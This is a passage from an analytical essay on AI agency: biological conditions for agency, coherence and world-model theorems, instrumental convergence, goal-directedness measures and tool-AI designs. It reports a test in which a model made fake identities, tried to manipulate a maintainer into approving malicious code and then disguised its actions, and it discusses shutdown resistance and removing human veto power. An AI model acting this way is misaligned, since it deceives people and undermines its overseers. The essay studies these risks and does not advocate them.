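| Model with lasting memory that wakes on a schedule | No | Largely | No |
| Model that rewrites its own instructions | Not usually | Largely | Not usually |
| Model that must pay for its computing | No | Largely | Not from the budget alone |
| Robot that repairs itself | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A lasting memory lets a model's past activity affect what it does next, and a schedule lets it act without waiting for a person. These changes answer two of Barandiaran and Almendros's complaints about asymmetry. If the model can also change its own schedule, it controls when its next interaction begins. The timer can count even though an engineer installed it, since people wake partly because of a body clock they didn't choose. But the body makes and maintains its clock, and the model doesn't make or maintain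 its timer. The model's memory is just as inert, since a file of notes stays the same whether or not anyone reads it, and none of these additions gives the model a norm.

The biological account requires a system's goals to come from its own organisation, and a system can choose a new goal by editing its instructions without meeting this condition. Its earlier instructions and training shape the edit, and the new goal needn't have anything to do with keeping the system going. For example, a system that replaces "sort these invoices" with "collect pictures of lighthouses" is no more or less likely to persist as a result.

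A variation on this case comes closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose the software wipes the instructions after every session and keeps only what the model has written out again. Only instructions that lead the model to copy them would survive. Their survival would be precarious and would depend on the behaviour they produce, much as a habit's does. If several of them depended on one another, and the model detected when one was being lost and acted to save it, someone who accepts that networks of habits can be agents would have trouble explaining why this network couldn't be an agent whose end is to preserve its own text.

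**Paying for computing.** Suppose an agent has *M* dollars, earns *e* and spends *c* on computing each day, and its operator switches it off when the money runs out:

*M*<sub>t+1</sub> = *M*<sub>t</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub> − *c*<sub>t</sub>

A cell's energy store follows the same equation, with food in place of earnings. If the agent takes on more paid work when its balance is falling, its behaviour has the form of Di Paolo's adaptivity, but the equation doesn't specify whose norm the agent is following.

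The norm isn't external just because the operator imposed the budget, since bacteria didn't choose the laws of thermodynamics either. A better test is what would happen if somebody lifted the condition. If the operator cancelled the bill, the agent would run as before, because nothing in it was decaying. Nobody can cancel a bacterium's need for energy, which comes from how the bacterium is built. Renting computers from strangers would make the bill harder to escape, but the money would still only buy access to machines that other people maintain. A budget of this kind gives the agent a strong instrumental reason to earn but doesn't give it an end of its own.

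An agent could have intrinsic norms even if its budget were imposed. If it consisted of processes that had to keep renewing one another and would be permanently lost when the computing stopped, paying for computing would protect something the agent's own activity sustained. The norms would then come from that organisation, and the computing bill would be part of the agent's environment, like the price of food.

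A robot that replaces its own worn joints comes nearest to meeting all the conditions. Its parts deteriorate, and its own activity keeps it in working order. If it has two arms that can each rebuild the other, the arms depend on each other, though only on a small scale. When a failing joint causes the robot to look for a spare, its own upkeep helps explain its behavior.

Soto and Sonnenschein would object that the robot doesn't make its own materials. But people can't make vitamin C, so an agent can't be required to make everything it is made of, and it is hard to say how much it must make. Jaeger would add that one could move the controlling program to a new robot without harming the program, which suggests that only the body is precarious. Such a robot seems to partly meet the individuality and normativity conditions, and it would probably meet them more fully if it made more of its own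 parts, including whatever its program runs on.

Including a person is a much quicker way to get a machine into a system that meets the conditions. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a human combined with a machine, or a group of people, can satisfy the conditions because some or all of its members are alive, even if the whole is not. On this view, Sumner and the loops together might be an agent even if the loops alone were not. Tomczyk also holds that an autonomous system needn't be biologically alive.

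### Whether a system without its own ends can be dangerous

Jaeger comes close to saying that if AI systems aren't agents, we can stop worrying about their acting against us. Jaeger thinks it extremely unlikely that a misaligned general intelligence will escape its computing environment, and wants attention to go to deceptive and harmful uses of narrow AI, which Jaeger wants regulated urgently. Soto and Sonnenschein likewise think that the pressing problem is the harm that designers and users may do with AI. These harms are real, but the reasons for setting aside the danger of AI systems acting against us are weak.

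A test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, shows why. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the model was pursuing its assigned goal in a cybersecurity exercise. It researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

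To do this, a system has to keep working towards its target, find another way when one fails, and have some means of affecting people or computers. It doesn't have to maintain itself or be worse off if it fails. The maintainer would have received the same messages from the same fake people if Mythos 5 had met all three biological conditions. AI can do some kinds of harm with fewer of these abilities, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger the wrong advice. But people fear that agents in particular will work around whoever tries to stop them, and a system can do that only if it pursues a goal effectively, whether or not the goal is its own.

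Functional accounts are more useful here because they describe the abilities that make such behaviour possible. Butlin describes a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which lets a system fetch a key to open a door and could equally lead it to obtain a password or avoid being switched off. Dung tentatively suggests that an account of agency may help explain when AI systems would seek power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy as a loose proxy for a system's causal power. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, a difference that does not depend on where the advisers' goals came from.

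Barandiaran and Almendros agree with Jaeger that language models aren't agents, but don't think this should reassure people. They say a familiar argument overlooks what these systems can do. According to this argument, the systems are merely statistical, so the main risk is that people take them too seriously, and the risk will fade once everyone understands that they are merely statistical.

They do think that the absence of agency might be a safety feature, since a system that creates its own norms can accept outside commands but can also revolt. The advantage is real but limited, because a system with only an assigned goal may still resist shutdown. In principle, withdrawing that goal would remove its reason to resist, which would not be possible if the system's end were its own continuation, since nobody would have assigned that end. This difference may not help an operator who can't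 reach the system or whom it has deceived.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) agrees with Jaeger that current machines pursue only goals set from outside, but sees a danger that Jaeger does not, which is that engineers could build, deliberately or by accident, machines that gather their own energy and reproduce. Such machines could be dangerous without being clever, since bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do, and a crude robot that could make its own replacements might spread like zebra mussels. Hossaini therefore recommends limits on machines that draw energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to detect any that have started doing so. These measures might catch the self-repairing robot of the last example if it began to build others, but they wouldn't stop a model that runs on its developer's electricity from deceiving a software maintainer to complete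 an assigned task.

Having no ends of its own makes a system more dangerous in at least one way. People with power have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that language automata could take over this work and remove the human capacity to disobey, on which resistance has often depended.

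## What mathematical results say about competence, models and goals

Nobody has proved that every sufficiently competent system must pursue a goal. If someone did, engineers could stop looking for exceptions, and the choice of a definition of agency would matter much less. Several theorems are close enough to this claim that people cite them as proof of it, but each assumes a goal, or preferences that serve the same purpose, and its conclusion is about something else.

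### Coherence arguments

Suppose a traveller prefers a ticket to Rome over one to Oslo, Oslo over Lisbon, and Lisbon over Rome, and will pay a euro to swap any ticket for one she prefers. She starts with Rome. A dealer can swap her Rome ticket for Lisbon, then Lisbon for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome. She now has the ticket she started with and is three euros poorer. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump, and she can avoid it by having preferences that don't run in a circle.

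Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. As the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. Proponents argue that an advanced AI system won't follow dominated strategies, because it would be giving up things it cares about for nothing. They claim that the only way to avoid such strategies is to act as if maximising expected utility, and conclude that advanced systems will act that way. They often add that these systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

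A utility function *u* assigns a number to each possible outcome. If an action leads to outcome *o*<sub>i</sub> with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, its expected utility is Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*u*(*o*<sub>i</sub>). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles fit this formula if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
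- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble with some chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the results that AI safety researchers usually cite and finds that none of them shows that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive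 preferences.

Completeness is the weakest point. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. If the dollar makes no difference, she has a gap in her preferences, which no utility function can represent.

A dealer might try to exploit her. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and he offers the album for both. She doesn't prefer what she has to the album, so she may accept. He then offers the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again, losing a dollar overall. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the egg alone because she has already given up the egg with the dollar, and she keeps the album. Thornley shows that if her strict preferences are transitive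 and she can foresee the trades, the rule protects her from every money pump that exploits her preference gaps and never makes her act against a preference. The best available money-pump arguments for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't apply to her either.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a more formal version of this reply. It adds that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent can't feasibly compute the choices that would maximise expected utility, so even a very capable system could only approximate them.

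Shah's objection would hold even if advanced systems met all four conditions. For any system, one can define a utility function over complete histories of what it might do. A history gets the value 1 if every action in it is the one the system's own policy would produce, and 0 otherwise. The system always gets 1, the highest possible value, so it maximises expected utility. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. By the same construction, the traveller who pays three euros for her own ticket is coherent if her utility function ranks that series of trades highest. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour once it applies to whole histories.

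The argument does rule out some behaviour if utility can depend only on outcomes, such as which ticket the traveller ends up with and how much money she has left. Paying to go in a circle is then a mistake. No theorem about coherence justifies this restriction, but the method of training might. Reinforcement learning that scores results will penalise going round in circles, so it tends to produce systems whose behaviour depends on outcomes. This is a fairly good reason to expect goal-directed AI from developers who train this way, but it is a claim about training and needs evidence from trained systems.

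Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah concedes too little. A system with conflicting preferences about outcomes can get more of what it prefers by resolving the conflicts, and doing so makes it favour certain outcomes more consistently. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise separates the logical point that coherence permits any behaviour from the possibility that systems become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. Grace's argument is convincing for a system that already cares somewhat about outcomes, but it gives no reason why the twitching robot would start to care about them.

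Maximising expected utility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a goal. The robot maximises a utility function but does not steer towards anything. The woman with the egg could spend years searching for her album even though no utility function can represent her preferences.

### Good regulator theorems

Another line of work concludes that a successful controller must contain a model. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and a good one makes the result vary as little as possible.

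Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't support the title of their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a good regulator responds in the same way whenever the system is in the same state. Conant and Ashby counted this rule as a model, but the rule can be to give the same response every time. If keeping a valve shut holds the pressure in a tank steady in all weathers, the best regulator keeps the valve shut, and by their definition it is a model of the weather.

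Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with research on artificial life, which has produced many devices that perform their tasks with no apparent model. They repair the theorem by redefining "model" so that a system has one if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently as it acts and receives information.

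In this framework, time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. The system has an internal state *x* and the environment has a state *y*. At each step the system acts according to *x*, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and *x* changes in response. The good set *G* contains the combinations of *x* and *y* that count as success. For a thermostat that should hold a room between 19 and 25 °C, *G* contains every combination in which the temperature is in that range.

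For example, suppose the thermostat reads whole degrees, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each reading, the thermostat turns the heater on at 20 °C or below, turns it off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The good set then has 14 combinations, since there are seven temperatures and the heater can be on or off.

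Two of these combinations lead to failure. A room at 25 °C with the heater on will be at 26 °C one step later, and a room at 19 °C with the heater off will be at 18 °C. The room stays in range forever if it starts from any of the other 12 combinations. Those 12 form a regulating set *R*, a non-empty part of the good set that the thermostat and room never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call a system a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

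An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat by listing the temperatures that go with each of its states in the regulating set:

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}

A thermostat "believes" that the temperature is between 19 and 24 °C when its heater is on, and between 20 and 25 °C when it is off. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined in this way always change as a careful reasoner's would, if the reasoner may also forget things. For instance, the thermostat may just have read 22 °C, but its state records only whether the heater is on. They also prove that a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs of this kind to it under which its goal is always met.

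The theorem applies to every good regulator because the model can be trivial. A doorstop, for example, is a good regulator of a door. It has only one state, so an observer always attributes the same belief to it, that the door and its surroundings are in some state from which the door will stay open. Calling this a model doesn't help explain how a doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change in detailed ways with each clue. The thermostat has only two beliefs, which overlap, so it is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

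The observer also chooses which regulating set to use, where the system ends and its environment begins, and what counts as success. In the example, the observer could leave out the extreme temperatures and use a smaller regulating set of eight combinations. The thermostat would then "believe" that the room is between 20 and 23 °C when the heater is on and between 21 and 24 °C when it is off, although nothing about the thermostat has changed. The observer's choices aren't entirely free, since no regulating set could include a room at 25 °C with the heater on. But the theorem takes the good set as given, so it can't show that a competent system must have a goal. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could follow the enactive approach and define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. The theorem would apply to that choice too, but it gives no reason to prefer it.

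### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, because they recover how the environment actually works rather than beliefs that an observer attributes to the system. Roughly, if a system can reach a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can observe its choices under different goals can work out how its environment behaves. The system must therefore contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict how the environment responds to actions.

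They assume an environment with a finite number of states. When the system takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The system can always see which state it is in, it has at least two actions, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

A goal in this framework is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the system has to reach immediately, at the next step, or at any later time. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The system's policy is π(*a* | *h*; ψ), where *h* is the history so far and ψ is the goal. The system counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any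 policy could have, where δ is the system's failure rate relative to the best policy.

Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action has an even chance of leading to some state, so *P* = 0.5, and the system does at least 80 per cent as well as the best policy, so δ = 0.2. If the system can handle goals of depth 51, the error in estimating *P* is at most √(0.5 / 40), or about 0.11. At depth 501 the limit falls to √(0.5 / 400), or about 0.035. Long goals matter more than a high success rate, since *P* can still be estimated to within 0.1 from a system that does only a tenth as well as the best policy at depth 501.

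The limit is much less informative for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error at depth 51 with δ = 0.2 can be as large as 0.022, more than twice the probability. A system can therefore be competent by this standard and still badly wrong about rare events.

The proof works by offering the system a choice that amounts to a bet. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7, and someone wants to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. She gives it a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press a green button first and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes, or press a red button first and then have the door open more than *r* times. For *r* = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 0.35, so a competent robot presses red. For *r* = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 0.62, so it presses green. The switch at seven out of ten gives an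 estimate of 0.7, and longer sequences of pushes give finer estimates. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

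### How much the theorem depends on its goals

For goals that a system must reach with its very next action, however, Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal and yet reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An estimate of one of these probabilities from the policy could be off by as much as 1, the largest possible error. The policy only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, and that action is the same whether two actions have chances of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. A system can therefore do one-step tasks optimally without a world model, although it may have one anyway.

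The theorem also doesn't apply to thermostats or *E. coli*, because neither can take on a range of goals. So it gives no reason to think that a system needs a model of its circumstances to adjust to them in a fixed way.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumptions that the system never acts at random and that it fully sees the state of its environment. The theorem still holds, with a somewhat larger error, as long as δ is below one half. At one half the proof fails, because a robot could toss a coin to choose between the green and red buttons. It would then do at least half as well as the best policy on every such goal, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough when the policy isn't random, so the system has to be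 competent at far fewer tasks.

Cifuentes's proof for hidden states makes the theorem seem less surprising. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so once the system has pressed the right button, it can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. The only skill it needs is knowing which bet is better. It needn't be able to tell that it has reached its goal. Cifuentes says that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized, and that it does not hold if the goals concern what the system can observe instead of the hidden states.

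The proof shows, roughly, that a system that bets well on every question about its environment must have learned the probabilities of what happens there. This was still worth proving, because some engineers hoped to build general agents that never learned how the world works. But betting well on every question is an unusual kind of competence, and the Bun port, for example, doesn't obviously involve it. Nobody knows whether Claude meets the condition for a codebase of half a million lines, which is much more complicated than a 20-state grid.

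Adapting to a changed environment requires even more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that a system able to cope with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The robot can reach any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp. But the difference matters if somebody removes the lamp, because the buzzer may no longer sound. Both theorems support the claim that broad adaptability requires knowledge of the world.

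Neither result supports the claim that competence requires a goal of one's own. In the 2025 theorem, whoever runs the test supplies the goal ψ as an input to the policy. Richens and colleagues explain their result by comparing their method with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from a policy and a set of goals. It can't also discover a goal, because it needs the goals as inputs.

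The theorem assumes that the system steers towards whatever goal it receives. Every system it covers is goal-directed in that sense, but only because the definition of competence requires it. If someone gave a robot the goal of opening a door on Monday and the opposite goal on Tuesday, the theorem would apply on both days. It leaves open whether the robot would do anything if nobody gave it a goal.

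Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the information for a world model is in the system, not that the system uses it for planning. They also note that some researchers want to build a world model without an agent, which the theorem doesn't rule out. However, they point out that a world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A developer who built a model without an agent would therefore have done much of the work of building an agent.

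### Instrumental convergence

The theorems so far don't show that competence produces goals. The instrumental convergence argument is about systems that already have them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same means, such as protecting themselves, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. More computing power can help both a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes, and neither can pursue its goal after it is switched off.

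If a system pursues a goal that takes some time to reach, staying in operation would help it reach that goal, and the system can recognise this and act on it, then it has a reason to stay in operation. This holds whether the goal is assigned or the system's own.

A small calculation shows why different goals might so often share the same means. Imagine a robot that can either switch itself off or stay on and go to one of three rooms. If we know nothing about its goal and think each of these four final states is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that it does best by staying on. With 99 rooms, the chance is 99 per cent. Switching off is a poor choice for most goals because it leads to only one of the possible final states.

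In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They considered environments with certain symmetries, in which one action leads to options that include, in effect, copies of everything the other action leads to. For most reward functions in such environments, they showed, the best policy keeps the larger set of options open. "Most" here means most possible reward functions, regardless of which ones developers are likely to use. A developer could choose a reward that makes switching off on request the best thing to do. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and training may produce a system that is far from optimal or steers towards something other than its reward.

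Both arguments also depend on how far ahead a system's goals extend. If the robot's goal concerns only the result of its next movement, it gains nothing by keeping rooms available for later. Goals limited to the next step therefore weaken both arguments, since they neither require a world model nor give the system a reason to avoid shutdown. Similarly, if the twitching robot's utility function rewards only following its existing policy, and that policy is to twitch until somebody unplugs it, the robot has no reason to guard the plug.

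*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the conditional to human oversight by treating people's power to override a system as a loss to the system, whatever its goal is. Suppose that finishing a task is worth *V* to a system, that an unfinished task is worth nothing, and that people will stop the system with probability *q*. Their power to do so lowers the expected value of trying by *qV*. The system would gain by removing that power if it gave up less than *qV* to do so, whether the task is curing a disease or counting paper clips. The calculation changes if the system also values something that *V* leaves out, such as being stoppable.

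*The Veto Variable* requires a system to have only one property, goal-directedness, which it defines as behaviour that comes close to maximising some objective, whether a designer specified the objective or it emerged in training. Taken literally, this definition has the same weakness as coherence, because all behaviour maximises some objective. The paper's conclusion holds only if the objective depends on future states and an override would make it harder to achieve.

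Whether real systems have such objectives is an empirical question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes an interview with a researcher who said that AI systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. The researcher thought that theory makes power-seeking easier to predict once systems are goal-directed, but that nobody knew how much more goal-directed they would become. Systems have changed a great deal since 2023, but the theory still can't establish that they have such objectives.

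### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The coherence arguments fail partly because any behaviour fits some utility function. One remedy is to measure how much better than guessing a particular utility function predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

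To calculate MEG, one first picks a utility function *U* and the decisions to examine. For each level of success at *U*, from terrible to perfect, one finds the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in every other respect. These maximum-entropy policies represent what one would expect from systems that pursue *U* with different amounts of skill. Then one finds the policy among them that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and measures how much better it predicts than a uniform guess:

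MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π<sup>maxent</sup>(*D* | Pa<sub>*D*</sub>) − log(1 / |dom(*D*)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the maximum-entropy policies for *U*. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and then moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A uniform guess between the two options has a log probability of log(½), or −0.69 in natural logarithms.

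If the mouse goes to the cheese half the time, no policy predicts it better than guessing, and MEG is 0. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Subtracting the −0.69 for guessing gives a MEG of 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 1, so its average log probability is 0 and MEG is 0.69. These values are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats is one bit.

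A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because reliably avoiding something is no more likely to be accidental than reliably seeking it. They mention that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score.

Doubling every utility, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change a system's score on this measure. The score is never negative, and it can't exceed the sum of log |dom(*D*)| over the decisions. It is zero for any utility that the system can't affect. If nobody knows what a system's goal might be, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on where the cheese ends up.

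MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns, in which an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the agent's policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the target area, and measured agents that performed it perfectly. The score for the actual reward fell, because when many policies succeed, success is weak evidence that a system is aiming at anything. The score over all the utility functions they considered stayed high, because the agents headed for the nearest target squares, so their behaviour looked aimed at those squares in particular.

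These results show that competence and goal-directedness differ on this measure. An agent can do an easy task perfectly and still get a low score. A mouse that reliably runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, even though it is very bad at getting cheese.

### What the measure depends on

MEG can distinguish the twitching robot from the mouse only if the observer chooses suitable variables. If the utility function can depend on the robot's own movements, the robot and anything else that behaves predictably get the highest possible score. If it can depend only on the state of the room, and twitching changes nothing in the room, the robot scores zero. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. If a system is steering towards something that the observer didn't think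 to include, its score will be misleadingly low.

They also prove that the measure can't always distinguish an instrumental goal from a final one. If a system's decisions can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. An evaluator therefore needn't wait a week to find evidence of a long-term goal, but may be unable to tell whether tomorrow's state is the system's final goal or a means to a later one.

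Changing the situation might help with that, but MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run various policies in the environment, and it may take too much computing for large problems.

Rajcic and Søgaard use further variations on the mouse example to argue that no such measure is objective. Besides the maze without cheese, they imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse that wants to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. In both cases, a system with the goal behaves exactly like one without it.

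These cases are less damaging if MEG is read as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. The stone has no alternatives, so its behaviour gives no evidence of a craving, and zero is the correct score. The cases do show that a score of zero can't prove that a system has no goal, which matters for using MEG to certify an AI system as a harmless tool.

The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger, and in a simple maze all of these predict the same movements. An experimenter can rule out some descriptions by offering other foods or feeding the mouse beforehand, but after each experiment some still fit equally well. For an AI system, the difference between two such descriptions can be important. In the Bun port, for example, the difference between code that compiles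 and code that works was important.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze. If the mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's choice, which depends in turn on the first mouse's choice. Game theory can handle this in small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially. Holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating that mouse as part of the other's environment avoids the problem, but the score then applies only while that policy stays the same. This is a practical difficulty for AI systems in which dozens of agents respond to one another.

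*The Veto Variable* answers the general worry about observers by saying that MEG makes the interpretation explicit and measures it relative to stated candidates. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they hold that MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system. Once somebody has stated the variables and utility functions, the score is a fact about the system that anyone can check. Whether those were the right ones to state remains open, much as Abel and colleagues argued about reference frames.

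Even an uncontested score wouldn't show whose goal a system was pursuing. Suppose someone trains a mouse to obey two signals, one for fetching the cheese and one for avoiding it, and gives each signal half the time. The mouse obeys perfectly. If the utility function depends only on the cheese, the mouse scores 0, because it gets the cheese exactly half the time and no preference about cheese helps predict its movements. If the utility function may also depend on the signal, the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction for any system that takes goals as input. The score then shows that the mouse reliably obeys the signals, but a mouse that wanted obedience for its own sake would get the same score as one that obeyed only because its trainer fed it afterwards.

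## Designs meant to be capable without goals of their own

No theorem rules out a highly capable system that has no goals of its own, and several researchers have tried to design one. Most of their designs separate a system's knowledge from decisions about what to do, and they differ over who or what should make those decisions.

### Tool AI

An early proposal of this kind was tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The Singularity Institute was a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worried about giving it the wrong goals. Karnofsky thought the group had neglected the possibility of tool AI.

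Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It plans routes better than most people can, but it only displays them and does nothing to persuade a driver who ignores its suggestion. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects, and other actions that also score well. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user, because it has no goal that depends on which option the user picks.

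Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that Google Maps is a poor guide to more powerful systems. Drivers can judge a route because they care mostly about how long it takes. But the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings combined 107 algorithms, and explaining any one of its predictions would have been much harder. A plan for curing a disease could have thousands of steps whose effects no user could foresee, so the tool would have to choose what to mention and how to explain it. If it chose an explanation by predicting the user's reaction, it would be selecting words for their effect on the user, as a manipulator does.

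The reply shows that leaving the final decision to a person doesn't make a tool safe, but not that a powerful tool must have goals, since a program could report the expected survival rate and side effects of every treatment in a fixed format. Users would probably find such a report less helpful, though, and a designer trying to improve it would be tempted to train the tool on users' responses.

### Bounded services

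The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work among AI tools. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argued that these tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, without any part of it being an agent. He set out this view at length in 2019 under the name "comprehensive AI services".

A service in this sense takes a defined task, works on it with limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. One service might translate a contract and another design a circuit board. If people need something that no existing service can do, other services can collect training data, then train and test a new system. The collection could then learn to do almost anything, though no single service would need goals about what happened after it delivered its result.

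The Bun port was organised rather like this. Each copy of Claude had a narrow job, but the system as a whole kept working towards passing tests. *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns more generally that a system of tools could acquire the properties of an agent even if every component is a specialised tool. A defender of Drexler could reply that the port's overall goal was in loops that Sumner wrote and could edit. That is an advantage over a goal hidden inside a model, but only as long as somebody still understands the loops.

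### Systems that answer questions or look one step ahead

A simpler restriction is to build a system that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle. Its answers still affect the world, because people act on them. Suppose depositors ignore a forecast that their bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing, but rush to withdraw their money if they read that the chance is 90 per cent. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle should give.

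Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an oracle aiming at long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. One of their remedies is to ask the oracle for a probability assuming nobody will see its answer. The oracle then gains nothing by influencing readers, but its forecast may be wrong once people see it.

Another restriction concerns how far ahead a system looks. In reinforcement learning, designers can multiply each later reward by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the system learns to maximise

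*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

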